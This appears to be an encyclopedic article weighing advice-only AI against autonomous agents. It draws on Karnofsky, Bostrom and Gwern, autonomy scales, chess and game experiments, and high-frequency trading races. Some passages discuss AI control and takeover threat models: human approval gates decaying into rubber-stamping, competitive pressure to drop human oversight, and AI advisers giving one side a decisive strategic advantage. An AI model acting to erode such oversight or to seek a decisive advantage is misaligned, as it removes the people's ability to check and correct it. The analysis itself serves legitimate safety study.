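# Advice-only AI in competition with autonomous AI agents

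## Advisers, agents and the cost of waiting for a human

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can give a person an answer, a forecast or a plan and leave that person to decide and act, or it can choose an action and carry it out without anyone's approval. Most organisations that use AI do some of both. Some firms, states or laboratories may use AI only for advice, because they fear accidents or because the law requires it, while their rivals let AI act at machine speed. Since about 2012, writers on AI safety have argued over how much that restraint disadvantages those who practise it and whether better advice could make up for it. For years they had little beyond reasoning to go on, but trading, cyber operations, war and AI research have since supplied some evidence.

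An *advice-only actor* is one whose AI supplies answers, forecasts and plans while people make every decision and carry it out. An *AI agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions itself, without a person approving each one. Everyday usage is looser, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition in the field. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. By Anthropic's definition, a system that searches the web for an hour and then gives its user a memo is an agent. In a contest between rivals, it is closer to an adviser, because a person still has to read the memo and act on it.

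*Decision latency* is the time between an event and the response to it, including any wait for a person. The *decision window* is the time within which a response still has value. A company weighing a merger has a window of weeks, while a driver whose car starts to skid has perhaps a second.

### Tools, oracles and agents

The best-known version of the distinction comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed future AI would be an agent, when it might be a "tool".

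Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, along with other high-scoring options, while the agent executes A. In this picture, the programs differ only in the last step, so the owner of an agent could turn it into a tool by replacing one instruction, without making it less intelligent. Karnofsky thought the default picture of a general AI should be a tool, and that such an AI would be far safer than an agent.

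In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided AI systems differently, into *oracles*, which only answer questions; *genies*, which carry out a command and then wait for another; and *sovereigns*, which act on their own in pursuit of possibly long-range objectives. Grace's reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15* (2014) explains that an oracle may be a mere tool, or it may be an AI with goals of its own that its makers have confined to answering questions. On Karnofsky's account, tools have no goals at all. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines an oracle purely by its behaviour, as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. That definition is enough for comparing speed, since tools and oracles both hand over their output and stop. Whether an adviser has goals matters more for whether its user can trust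 the advice.

Karnofsky later lost some confidence in the idea. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled once seeing the tool-agent distinction as a strong candidate explanation for why so few experts worried about AI. The longer personal document it summarizes, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives a technical reason for the change. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward, may make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but also a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

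### Between advice and autonomy

Real arrangements fall along a range. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, each defined by the user's role. An *operator* plans and directs the work and calls on the AI for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and tasks with the AI. A *consultant* provides preferences and expertise while the AI leads. An *approver* hears from the AI only when it runs into an obstacle or needs to take a consequential action. An *observer* can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank created for undersea teleoperation, long before language models.

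An advice-only actor keeps its people in the operator role but is slightly stricter, because an operator may tell the AI to carry out a small step and the actor's people may not. Its AI isn't necessarily weaker. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable system can be told to consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple task.

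Four arrangements matter most in a contest with fast rivals.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the action | Who carries it out | When the process waits for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A person | A person | At every decision |
| Pre-authorised rule | People, beforehand | A machine | Never, while the rule fits the event |
| Agent with approval gates | The agent, subject to a person's consent at set points | The agent | At the gates |
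| Full autonomy | The agent | The agent | Never |

An *approval gate* is a point at which an otherwise autonomous system stops until a person agrees. How much the gate slows the system depends on how often it stops. Grace observes in her notes on Bostrom that a daily check-in would barely slow an AI that does a great many tasks in between, but that requiring a person to understand every choice about the AI's internal resources would make it extremely slow. She adds that even a slowdown well worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe might be too large for a supervised AI to compete with an unsupervised one.

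Approval gates also tend to weaken over time. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems, because a user who has stopped paying attention will approve almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. This may well reflect earned trust rather than carelessness, but automatic approval removes the human check along with the wait.

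*Pre-authorised rules* are harder to classify. People approve a fixed response in advance, and a machine carries it out when a condition is met, such as selling if the price falls below 90 or cutting off any computer that sends more than a set number of messages a minute. The response comes at machine speed, but people made the decision earlier. An advice-only actor may therefore use such rules, and Karnofsky similarly allowed a tool a pre-determined, safe set of simple actions for collecting data. Computer scientists have long known that such rules work only in situations that somebody fully considered beforehand, a limit Lassiter and Bent describe in "reactive" systems, which run on condition-action rules and respond at once.

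The boundary between a pre-authorised rule and an agent blurs when the rule's condition calls for judgement. A rule such as "block whatever the model considers hostile" is approved in advance but works mostly like an agent, because nobody could have listed beforehand what it would block. A workable test is that the machine is making the decision if the people who approved the rule could not have predicted the response to a given event.

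### Amdahl's law

The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote the fullest case against relying on advice alone. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, begins with economics, and the core of the argument is *Amdahl's law*, a result from computer engineering: speeding up one part of a process cannot cut the total time below that of the parts left unchanged. Let h be the share of the original time that goes on the person, and let machines do the rest s times faster than before. Then

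speed-up of the whole = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1/h but never exceeds it. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the latency of a high-frequency trading algorithm, so h = 0.5 and improving the software can at most double the speed.

Suppose a decision takes ten minutes, five of computing and five of human thought. Software ten times faster cuts the total to five and a half minutes. Software a hundred times faster cuts it to five minutes and three seconds, so the advice-only actor gains little from the second improvement. A rival that uses the same software without the person takes thirty seconds with the first improvement and three seconds with the second. The rival was twice as fast before any improvement, and becomes 11 times as fast with the first and 101 times as fast with the second. This illustrates Gwern's remark that the gain from replacing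 the human grows as the AI gets better. Gwern argues that at some point it becomes worthwhile to swap the person for an AI that is worse in many respects but quicker or cheaper.

Gwern argues that people can add errors as well as delay. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the human partner went from an asset to a source of mistakes as the programs improved. People who mostly follow a machine's suggestions also lose the skill to check them, as drivers do with satellite navigation. But removing people has risks too, and Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital, where people could not work out what was going wrong before the losses mounted.

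The law describes a single chain of steps, each of which must wait for the one before. An actor with enough staff can run many such chains in parallel and make more decisions per day, though each decision still takes as long. The human share of the time can also shrink, because a clearer summary takes less time to read and a pre-authorised rule removes the wait where it applies. The law applies to the faster rival too. If both sides must run a 300-day drug trial and the slower side adds three days of deliberation, its rival finishes only about 1% sooner. Human delay is a severe handicap only where it makes up much of the time that remains after AI has sped up the other steps.

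In 2012, Karnofsky responded to a cruder version of the competitive argument, that somebody would build an agent to outrace other teams. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply concerns what should happen and leaves open how an actor who holds back would fare if those measures failed. Gwern predicts that such an actor would fare badly. He grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

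### An agent can always act as an adviser

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can refrain from every action except communicating, and it is then a tool. Whatever a tool can do therefore lies within what an agent can do, and the best result from a larger set of options cannot be worse than the best from a smaller set inside it:

best result over {advise, act} ≥ best result over {advise}

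An agent outperforms a tool when action helps and ties with it when action is useless. Bostrom made a similar but milder claim. He argued that all types of AI can more or less emulate one another, so they differ in how people might control them rather than in what they can ultimately achieve.

Gwern states two substantial assumptions. The agent must have enough data to learn where acting does not help and stop acting there. It must also have a long enough time horizon for the eventual gains to outweigh the losses from exploring. An agent that enters a new market or a new kind of war has little data on when not to act, and its owner may not survive some of its experiments.

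The inequality also compares the *best* agent with the best tool, while firms and armies deploy the agent they happen to have. An agent with an undiscovered flaw can do much worse than a cautious adviser. The proof also assumes a fixed environment, but when opponents react, an extra option can hurt its owner. For example, a state whose machines can strike on their own may frighten its neighbours into striking first, even if the machines would not have struck.

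Still, where the assumptions hold, an actor gains no advantage merely from using its AI only as an adviser. A rival with the same model can get the same advice, take its time when speed doesn't help, and act at once when it does. To keep up, the advice-only actor needs a lead in quality from another source, such as a stronger model, private data or more capable staff. It could also keep up if accidents set the rival back.

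Gwern's second argument, that acting makes an AI more intelligent, directly challenges that lead. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem or which experiment to run next will learn more from the same effort than one limited to a fixed data set. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the related claim that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. This hurts the advice-only actor less than it seems to, because AlphaGo practised inside a simulated game and a person can still use the finished program as an adviser. A ban on autonomous action limits an AI's intelligence only where the AI would have to learn by acting in the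 real world, with live customers or real opponents. Even there, people can run the experiments that the AI proposes, though more slowly.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has replied to Gwern that tools and agents will specialise. Barak accepts that people will build useful agents and does not hold that humans must always stay in the loop, but he argues that training a very large model to predict static data is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. He describes even the chatbots of the GPT-3.5 generation as an "intelligence forklift", the large model that took 99.9% of the computation, plus a light adapter that made it usable. That proportion describes an early generation of chatbots, and the trend since has favoured Gwern. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) already credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like generative AI but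 judged that Gwern was winning, because developers were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. If Barak is right, though, an advice-only actor can have a model as strong as anyone's, and Gwern's second argument loses most of its force, while the first, about waiting, is unaffected.

### Three ways delay hurts

When the first to arrive takes the whole prize, only the order of arrival matters. A one-second delay makes no difference if the nearest rival is two seconds behind, but it loses the prize if the rival is half a second behind. Better advice helps if it saves more time than the person adds, or if it points to prizes that nobody else has noticed.

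When an event sets the deadline, an actor can miss the decision window even without a competitor. If a response must come within five minutes and the person needs ten, the quality of the advice doesn't matter. If the window is an hour, the ten-minute delay does no harm and better advice leads to a better result. A small gain in speed can therefore matter a great deal if it brings the response inside the window, and otherwise makes no difference. Fast rivals matter when they can shorten the window, for instance by pressing an attack before a person can respond.

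Delays compound when work runs in repeated cycles and each improvement builds on the last. Suppose a rival and an advice-only actor start level and both improve by 1% per cycle. If the rival completes a cycle every day, and the advice-only actor takes 25% longer because people have to approve the next step, the rival will be about twice as advanced after one year and more than four times as advanced after two, even though no single delay does noticeable harm. Higher quality can make up for this kind of delay, but not for a missed window. The slower actor keeps level if each of its cycles yields 1.25% instead of 1%.

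Slower growth is also the most likely route to a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals. Bostrom's standard is high: Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, gives it as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A lost trade or a breached network rarely gives a rival that much power, but a compounding lead might, and so might winning a race to build a weapon that disarms everyone else. The size of the danger depends on how abruptly capabilities change. In the discussion of Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes could produce such an advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

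Advice can also provide such a lead. Bostrom warned, in a passage that Gwern quotes, that an oracle working as intended could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the same discussion as Christiano, imagined an AI that comes to power as "strategic advisor" to one side in a world war, with people doing the fighting. An actor that refuses to let AI act can therefore still gain a decisive advantage if the AI's advice is good enough to outweigh the time people take to use it.

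## Games and simulated trading: how far better decisions make up for delay

In a game or a simulated market, researchers can vary a player's reaction speed and the quality of its decisions separately, and measure how much each affects its results. This is rarely possible in real contests, because a firm or an army that reacts faster than its rivals usually differs from them in other ways too.

### When the world moves during the decision

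Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, built two tests of this kind for large language models. On an ordinary test, such as a set of mathematics problems, only the quality of the answer counts. In a market or a fight, the situation changes while the model is still computing. If a model observes the situation at time t and needs Δ to respond, Kang and colleagues score its action against the environment E as it is when the action arrives:

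total reward = Σ R(action at t + Δ, given E at t + Δ)

R is the reward for a single action, and the sum runs over all the actions. The formula contains no separate penalty for slowness, so a late action loses value only if something relevant has changed in the meantime. For example, an order to buy a share at $100 works just as well a second later if the offer is still there, but fails if another trader has taken it.

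Their trading test, HFTBench, replays second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024. Each model starts with $10,000 and sees the same information. Whenever the gap between the buying and selling price exceeds 2%, the models decide how to trade, and the simulated exchange gives better prices to those that respond sooner, an advantage that shrinks linearly with delay. To get different speeds, Kang and colleagues used several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and varied the number of bits in which each model stores its numbers. Fewer bits make a model faster, but too few ruin its answers.

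| Model size (parameters) | Average bits per number | Response time | Result for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | +17.2% |
| 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | +23.1% |
| 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | +26.5% |
| 14 billion | 6.4 | 623 ms | +12.9% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.9% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 | 386 ms | −7.3% |

The best of the larger models took nearly twice as long as the fastest of the smaller ones, but it made money while the smaller one lost it. In a nearly controlled comparison, a larger and a smaller model took about the same time (623 and 619 milliseconds), and the larger one gained 12.9% while the smaller one lost 3.3%, so the difference comes from the quality of their decisions. Speed also mattered. Reducing a model's precision from 16 bits to 8 barely harms its answers, and for the larger model it saved half a second and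 added six percentage points to its return. The smaller model lost more when it ran faster, which Kang and colleagues attribute to its poor decisions, because trading on them faster can increase the rate of loss.

The loss of six points per half-second gives a rough idea of how much waiting for a person's approval would reduce profit in this market. If the loss continued in a straight line, the larger model's profit would disappear at a delay of about 2.7 seconds. The 8-bit version already takes 801 milliseconds, so a person would have just under two seconds to read the recommendation, judge it and press a button. This estimate is good to an order of magnitude at best, because it extrapolates from two points and the longest delay in the experiment was 1.3 seconds.

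The percentages deserve little trust. They come from two shares on a single, unusual day, when stock markets fell steeply around the world. Kang and colleagues reported only the best setting for each model in their main comparison, which makes every model look better. They also chose how steeply the price worsens with delay. A steeper penalty would have eliminated the larger model's profit without improving the smaller one's trades. In real markets, as their appendix notes, other traders close such gaps within milliseconds, so every model in the table would have been too late. These limits should not affect the finding that a faster response is worth having only if the decision is good enough to make money.

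Speed counted for more in the second test, the fighting game StreetFighter. The best rating went to a 3-billion-parameter model that responded in 195 milliseconds, ahead of 7-billion-parameter models that needed 354 or 394. Kang and colleagues also played faster, compressed versions of the small model against the full-precision version, which needed 349 milliseconds. A version that responded in 222 milliseconds won 72.5% of the matches, and one that took about 200 won 80%. Further compression cut the response time to 178 milliseconds but made the model's answers so bad that it won only 12.5%.

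The game also limits the benefit of speed. A character can perform about five actions a second, so a response in less than 200 milliseconds has to wait for the previous action to finish. The fastest model in the ranking, with 1.5 billion parameters and a response time of 142 milliseconds, gained nothing from its extra speed and lost to better players. A fast rival's advantage therefore stops growing once it responds as quickly as the environment allows it to act. This limit does little to help an advice-only player in a fighting game, because nobody can read a suggestion and act on it five times a second.

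Developers of earlier game-playing agents had the opposite worry, that their programs would win on speed alone and prove nothing about strategy. In 2018 OpenAI raised the reaction time of OpenAI Five, its team of agents for the five-a-side battle game Dota 2, from 80 to 200 milliseconds. DeepMind limited AlphaStar, its agent for the war game StarCraft II, to 22 actions in any five seconds, after players complained that an earlier version had won battles with bursts of clicks no person could match. With these limits, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in 2019 and AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, StarCraft II's top league, so good decisions were enough to win at roughly human speed. But both programs carried out their own moves. A player using either one as an adviser would have had to notice, understand and execute each suggestion during the battle, which would have added to the program's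 own delay.

### Chess with a human partner

In chess, the position doesn't change while a player thinks, so advice can't become outdated and delay only uses up time on the clock. If advice-only AI can keep up with autonomous agents in any setting, it should be able to in chess.

For a while, chess players advised by a program did better than programs playing alone. According to Gwern's history of advanced chess, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the program was playing most of the game, and the people using it, often not even grandmasters, helped by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007 even a misplaced click could decide a game, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

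In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist and chess master Kenneth Regan measured how good human-engine teams were near their peak, using the eight big "freestyle" tournaments of 2005 to 2008, in which players could use computers as they liked. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 performances by these players and almost as many by engines playing alone in the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but just under half when ranked by the average size of their errors. The engines that did best on errors played at a slower time control than the teams, about two hours for the first 40 moves, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the teams. The results still suggest that people added something in those years, though less than the enthusiasm for human-machine partnership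 implied.

In a comment reproduced in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), Gwern estimated that teams of humans and AI were useful for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. One reader objected that nobody can generalise from games with complete information and a fixed set of moves to all human work. Gwern replied that people had been happy to generalise from chess while the teams were winning. The objection still has some force, because a general or a manager may know things that never reach the AI, while a chess player has no such private knowledge. That knowledge improves the decision, but the AI must still wait for the human to make it.

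Chess engines now have far better judgement than human players. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a series of fast online games in which an engine beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 to 2, despite starting each game without one of its knights. A person who overrules an adviser that strong will usually choose a worse move.

Correspondence chess has almost no time pressure. Players may consult engines and take days over a move, so taking ten minutes to read advice does not put a person at a disadvantage, and an advice-only player can do whatever an autonomous engine could. Nearly every game in the late stages of the world championship ends in a draw. Decisive games still occur in the earlier rounds, where people have access to the same engines, which suggests that some of them use the engines better than others do. At the top, though, having plenty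 of time has evened out the players and left very little room for better advice to win games.

### What a doubling of thinking time is worth

Chess ratings make it possible to state the exchange between quality and time as a number. On the Elo scale, which most of chess uses, a player with a lead of 200 points expects about 75% of the points in a match, counting a draw as half. If each doubling of thinking time adds g points, a lead of L points makes up for a shortage of time by a factor of

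2^(L/g)

If doubling an engine's thinking time is worth 50 rating points, a 200-point lead is worth four doublings, or 16 times the thinking time. The better engine with one second per move should then play about level with the worse one with 16 seconds.

How far better decisions make up for delay depends heavily on g. Regan (2014) recalled in *The New Chess World Champion* that ten years earlier people had estimated a doubling of speed to be worth 50 points, and that the estimate had since fallen to about 30.

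| Points gained per doubling | Shortage of time that a 200-point lead makes up for |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4-fold |
| 50 | 16-fold |
| 30 | about 100-fold |
| 25 | 256-fold |

Extra time helps weak or hurried players most. In *time odds matches* (2021), the chess programmer Ed Schröder ran eleven engines against copies of themselves with twice the time. Fruit 2.1, an old and comparatively weak engine, gained between 112 and 124 points from each doubling. Stockfish 14, the strongest of the eleven, gained 38 points when its time went from one second per move to two, and 24 when it went from eight to sixteen.

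A newer comparison supports the same conclusion. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, compares Stockfish 17 with the older Stockfish 14. In games of about ten seconds a side, the newer version led by 165 points at equal time. Giving the older version four times as long cut the lead to 42 points, or by about 62 points per doubling, and the two were about equal at six times as long. In one-minute games, the newer version led by 164 points at equal time, but giving the older one four times as long cut the lead only to 88, or by 38 points per doubling. With eight times as long, the older version was still 46 points behind, and the project puts the break-even point at sixteen times. The same lead in quality thus made up for a sixfold shortage of time in the short games and a sixteenfold shortage in the longer ones. For an advice-only actor, this means that better advice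 makes up for the least delay in the contests where time is shortest.

Larger leads in skill can make up for very large time handicaps. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (2026), a hobbyist's test on one desktop computer, goni-K26 gave Stockfish 18 nine seconds for a whole game and the much older engine Houdini 6 fifteen minutes. Stockfish won by 65.5 to 34.5. Against twenty other modern engines at the same odds, Houdini scored 52.5% after 240 games. So around a decade of progress in chess programming made up for about a hundredfold disadvantage in time, and somewhat more for the very best engine. Stockfish's announcement of version 19 reports a gain of up to 44 rating points over version 18, roughly what doubling its thinking time would add. But anyone can download the new version for free, so it helps an advice-only player only against a rival who hasn't done so.

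The size of a lead is also limited. Regan suggested that the top engines of 2014 might already be able to draw one game in five against any opponent. If so, no opponent could score more than 90% against them, so no rating lead over them could exceed about 380 points.

These figures compare engines given different amounts of time to calculate, and a human partner reduces that time. Suppose the pair has 30 seconds per move. If the person takes 15, the engine has half the time it would have had alone, a loss of one doubling, or 30 to 50 points. If the person takes 29, the engine has one second left and loses nearly five doublings, or roughly 150 to 250 points. A large enough lead in playing strength could make up for either loss. If the person needs 31 seconds per move, the pair eventually loses on time however good the advice is.

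Stockfish looks for the single best move by default, and asking it for alternatives weakens its play by dividing its effort. In the tests in *Useful data*, which used one-minute games with Stockfish 15.1, finding the two best moves made the engine 97 points weaker, and finding the best five made it 235 points weaker. At 50 points per doubling of thinking time, asking for the second move is equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of that time. Karnofsky's tool would have this disadvantage against his agent, because it also shows its user other high-scoring options.

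An advice-only player with a more powerful computer can make up for most of the calculation lost while the human partner reads, though it can't recover the reading time itself. In an older test on the same page, Stockfish gained 179 points from running on eight processor threads instead of one, and 218 from having eight times as long.

### Fast programs written by slow models

A slow adviser can also do its work before the contest begins. Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, had language models write small programs for a task the models were far too slow to do live. The model starts with a description of the task and a crude program. It writes a new version, runs it in a simulator, studies what went wrong and tries again. The best version then runs unchanged on an ordinary processor, without calling the language model.

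Zheng and colleagues tested programs written by ten AI models on 27 simulated tasks, from steering a taxi and playing Pong to making a humanoid figure walk, and scored the results from 0 to 1. The crude starting programs averaged 0.204. Programs written by Claude Opus 5, the best of the ten models, averaged 0.728. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, scored 0.656, and a small language model that made every decision during the task scored 0.239. Opus 5's programs completed all the tests in 96 seconds, while the small model took about 74 hours.

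For comparison, Zheng and colleagues let a large model, GLM-5.3, balance a pole on a moving cart directly. It earned a perfect score over 500 steps and took 9.4 hours, more than a minute per step. The simulator waited for each answer. Every step stands for a fiftieth of a second, so a real pole would have hit the ground long before the first answer arrived. Zheng and colleagues express the choice between the slow model and its program as a subtraction:

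slow model's advantage = its lead in decision quality − its extra loss from delay

When the second term is larger, the cruder program does better in practice. They also argue that quality and speed need not trade off at all. This is true in their tasks because the slow thinking happens before the event, and the program only has to carry out the result.

This is the most promising of these results for an advice-only actor, because a finished program is a pre-authorised rule that people can read before they approve it. Zheng and colleagues barred the programs from using outside code, files, networks or pretrained weights, which makes them easier to inspect than a neural network. However, people can't always foresee what a program will do by reading it. They can follow a rule for balancing a pole, but a program that controls the 17 joints of a humanoid may well behave in ways they didn't expect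 when they approved it.

The simulators also made the job easier than most contests would. Their rules stayed fixed, they scored each attempt exactly, and the model could fail any number of times. Opus 5's programs averaged 0.864 on tasks with a short list of possible actions, but only 0.633 on tasks that need continuous control. At least one program that improved a great deal in development did poorly in the final test. A market or an enemy that adapts would expose more such failures, and someone would then have to change the program.

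The human delay then returns, but once per revision instead of once per action. Opus 5 needed 23 hours for all 27 tasks, or about 51 minutes each. If a rival uses each new program immediately and an advice-only actor spends another eight hours checking it, the rival can revise about ten times as often. The effect of this depends on the opponent and on how much each revision adds. In these experiments, the first successful revision brought 69% of a run's total gain on average, so a side that had time for only one careful review would still get most of the benefit. Eight hours of checking hardly matters if conditions change once a month, but if they change every hour, the advice-only actor's program will be out of date before anyone has approved it.

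## High-frequency trading: where human reaction lost

Until the early 2000s, people handled most share trades. Computers now handle nearly all of them, and the fastest respond to a price change within a few millionths of a second. *High-frequency trading* is automated buying and selling at such speeds. It is the clearest real case of people losing to machines because machines react faster, and it is unusually easy to measure because exchanges record exactly when each order arrives.

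### How a price jump leaves stale quotes behind

On most exchanges, a trader can post an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and the offer stands until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. A *market maker* keeps two such offers, or quotes, open at once, one to buy and one to sell at a slightly higher price, and earns the difference, called the *spread*. If the value of the share changes, the old quote is called *stale*, and somebody else can profit by accepting it.

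Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, explain the problem with two securities that both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund that trades in New York. Over an hour or a minute their prices move almost perfectly together. Over a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), the correlation is only 0.007, because each security has its own market and news from one takes time to reach the other. One afternoon in August 2011, the futures price jumped by about 2.5 index points while the fund's price briefly stayed where it was. Such a jump sets off a race:

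1. The futures price rises in Chicago, so the fund in New York is now worth more.
2. Market makers in New York still have offers open to sell the fund at the old price.
3. They send messages to cancel those offers and post higher ones.
4. At the same moment, other traders send orders to buy the fund at the old price, and sell the futures at the new one.
5. The exchange's computer handles the messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a buy order comes before the cancellation, the market maker has to sell too cheaply.

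The buyer's gain is *latency arbitrage*, profit from reacting to public price information before others can update their quotes. Traders also call it sniping. It requires neither secret information nor better equipment. If N firms, including the market maker, see the jump at the same instant and use identical technology, the market maker has one chance in N of cancelling in time. Snipers therefore catch the stale quote with probability (N − 1)/N (Budish 2023, *Viewpoint*), or nine times out of ten when there are ten firms.

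Budish and colleagues blame these races on the way exchanges work, and propose that exchanges process orders in batches, for instance once a second. Under the existing design, better advice is almost useless because the correct action is obvious to everybody who sees the futures price, and a person who stops to read the advice loses the race.

### From milliseconds to nanoseconds

In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between Chicago and New York, at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5 milliseconds, which made the cable obsolete. Light needs roughly 8 milliseconds for the round trip, so almost no further gain was possible on that route.

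Budish and colleagues found that the median opportunity between the futures and the fund lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit per unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points. About a thousand such opportunities arose each day, worth some $75 million a year for this one pair of securities. Faster equipment only changed who could collect the money. The firms would collectively be better off if none invested in speed, but each gains by investing when the others don't, so no firm has a reason to stop on its own.

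A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react to a simple signal. The typical trading opportunity in 2005 lasted about half that long, so human traders were already too slow to catch it, and the competition after that was between machines.

Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that on Eurex, the company's derivatives exchange, the equipment imposes a minimum of 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) between sending a price message and receiving a trader's response. For the most active products, about ten firms respond in less than 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own systems add less than 43 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 13 metres. The exchange keeps the cables to its customers' machines equal in length to within 35 centimetres, so that no firm gains more than 1.75 nanoseconds from its computer's location.

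The fastest firms can start replying to a price message when its first bit arrives, up to 100 nanoseconds before the price and quantity, because waiting to read the whole message is too slow. If the rest of the message is of no interest, the firm changes the address on its half-sent reply so that the exchange discards it. This practice, known as speculative triggering, has led to a bitter dispute. According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*, the French trading firm Mosaic Finance alleges that rivals flooded Eurex with corrupted messages ahead of the price data, cost other participants €75 million and brought Mosaic close to insolvency. Eurex denies this. It has since changed how it counts messages towards its traffic limits, with a start date of 20 April 2026, and traders quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet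 switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* expect the change to end the technique. If Mosaic's account is right, a delay of nanoseconds nearly ruined a firm that already traded without a human in the loop.

### The races on the London Stock Exchange

For years nobody knew how common these races were, because ordinary market data show only orders that succeed or wait in the book. They omit attempts to snipe a quote that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's financial regulator required the exchange to hand over. The data cover the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days from August to October 2015, and contain about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to traders who had failed.

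Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second trader could not have been responding to the first. That usually meant within about 180 microseconds (millionths of a second), and never more than 500.

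The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because small random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order.

Human reaction time is 20,000 to 40,000 times as long as that usual margin. A day's races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted 0.043 seconds in total, just over a fifth of one human reaction time, but accounted for 22% of the day's trading volume.

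| Year | Quantity | Time | A 0.2-second reaction is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Median life of a Chicago–New York opportunity | 97 milliseconds | 2 |
| 2011 | Median life of a Chicago–New York opportunity | 7 milliseconds | 29 |
| 2015 | Usual winning margin in London | 5–10 microseconds | 20,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | Most that the ten or so fastest firms add to Eurex's minimum | 43 nanoseconds | 4.7 million |

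The rows measure different things, so they don't form a single trend, but a person is too slow for every one of them.

Six firms won 82% of the London races and had a similar share of the defeats, since they were mostly racing one another. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money one second later. But there are so many races that Aquilina and colleagues put the total at about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the British one. It rests on nine weeks at one exchange and ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. It also leaves out futures, currencies and bonds, where similar races take place.

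### What happened to the human traders

Speed alone did not defeat human traders, because for a while those at the New York Stock Exchange could make the machines wait. In *A Material Political Economy*, MacKenzie (2016) describes Automated Trading Desk, a firm that began trading by computer from Charleston, South Carolina, in 1989. Its programs could send orders to the booths of the exchange's "specialists", each of whom ran the market in particular shares. But a specialist could set up the terminal so that an order went through only when somebody pressed "enter". One of MacKenzie's interviewees said this gave the specialists "a ton of discretion" to wait for a moment that suited them.

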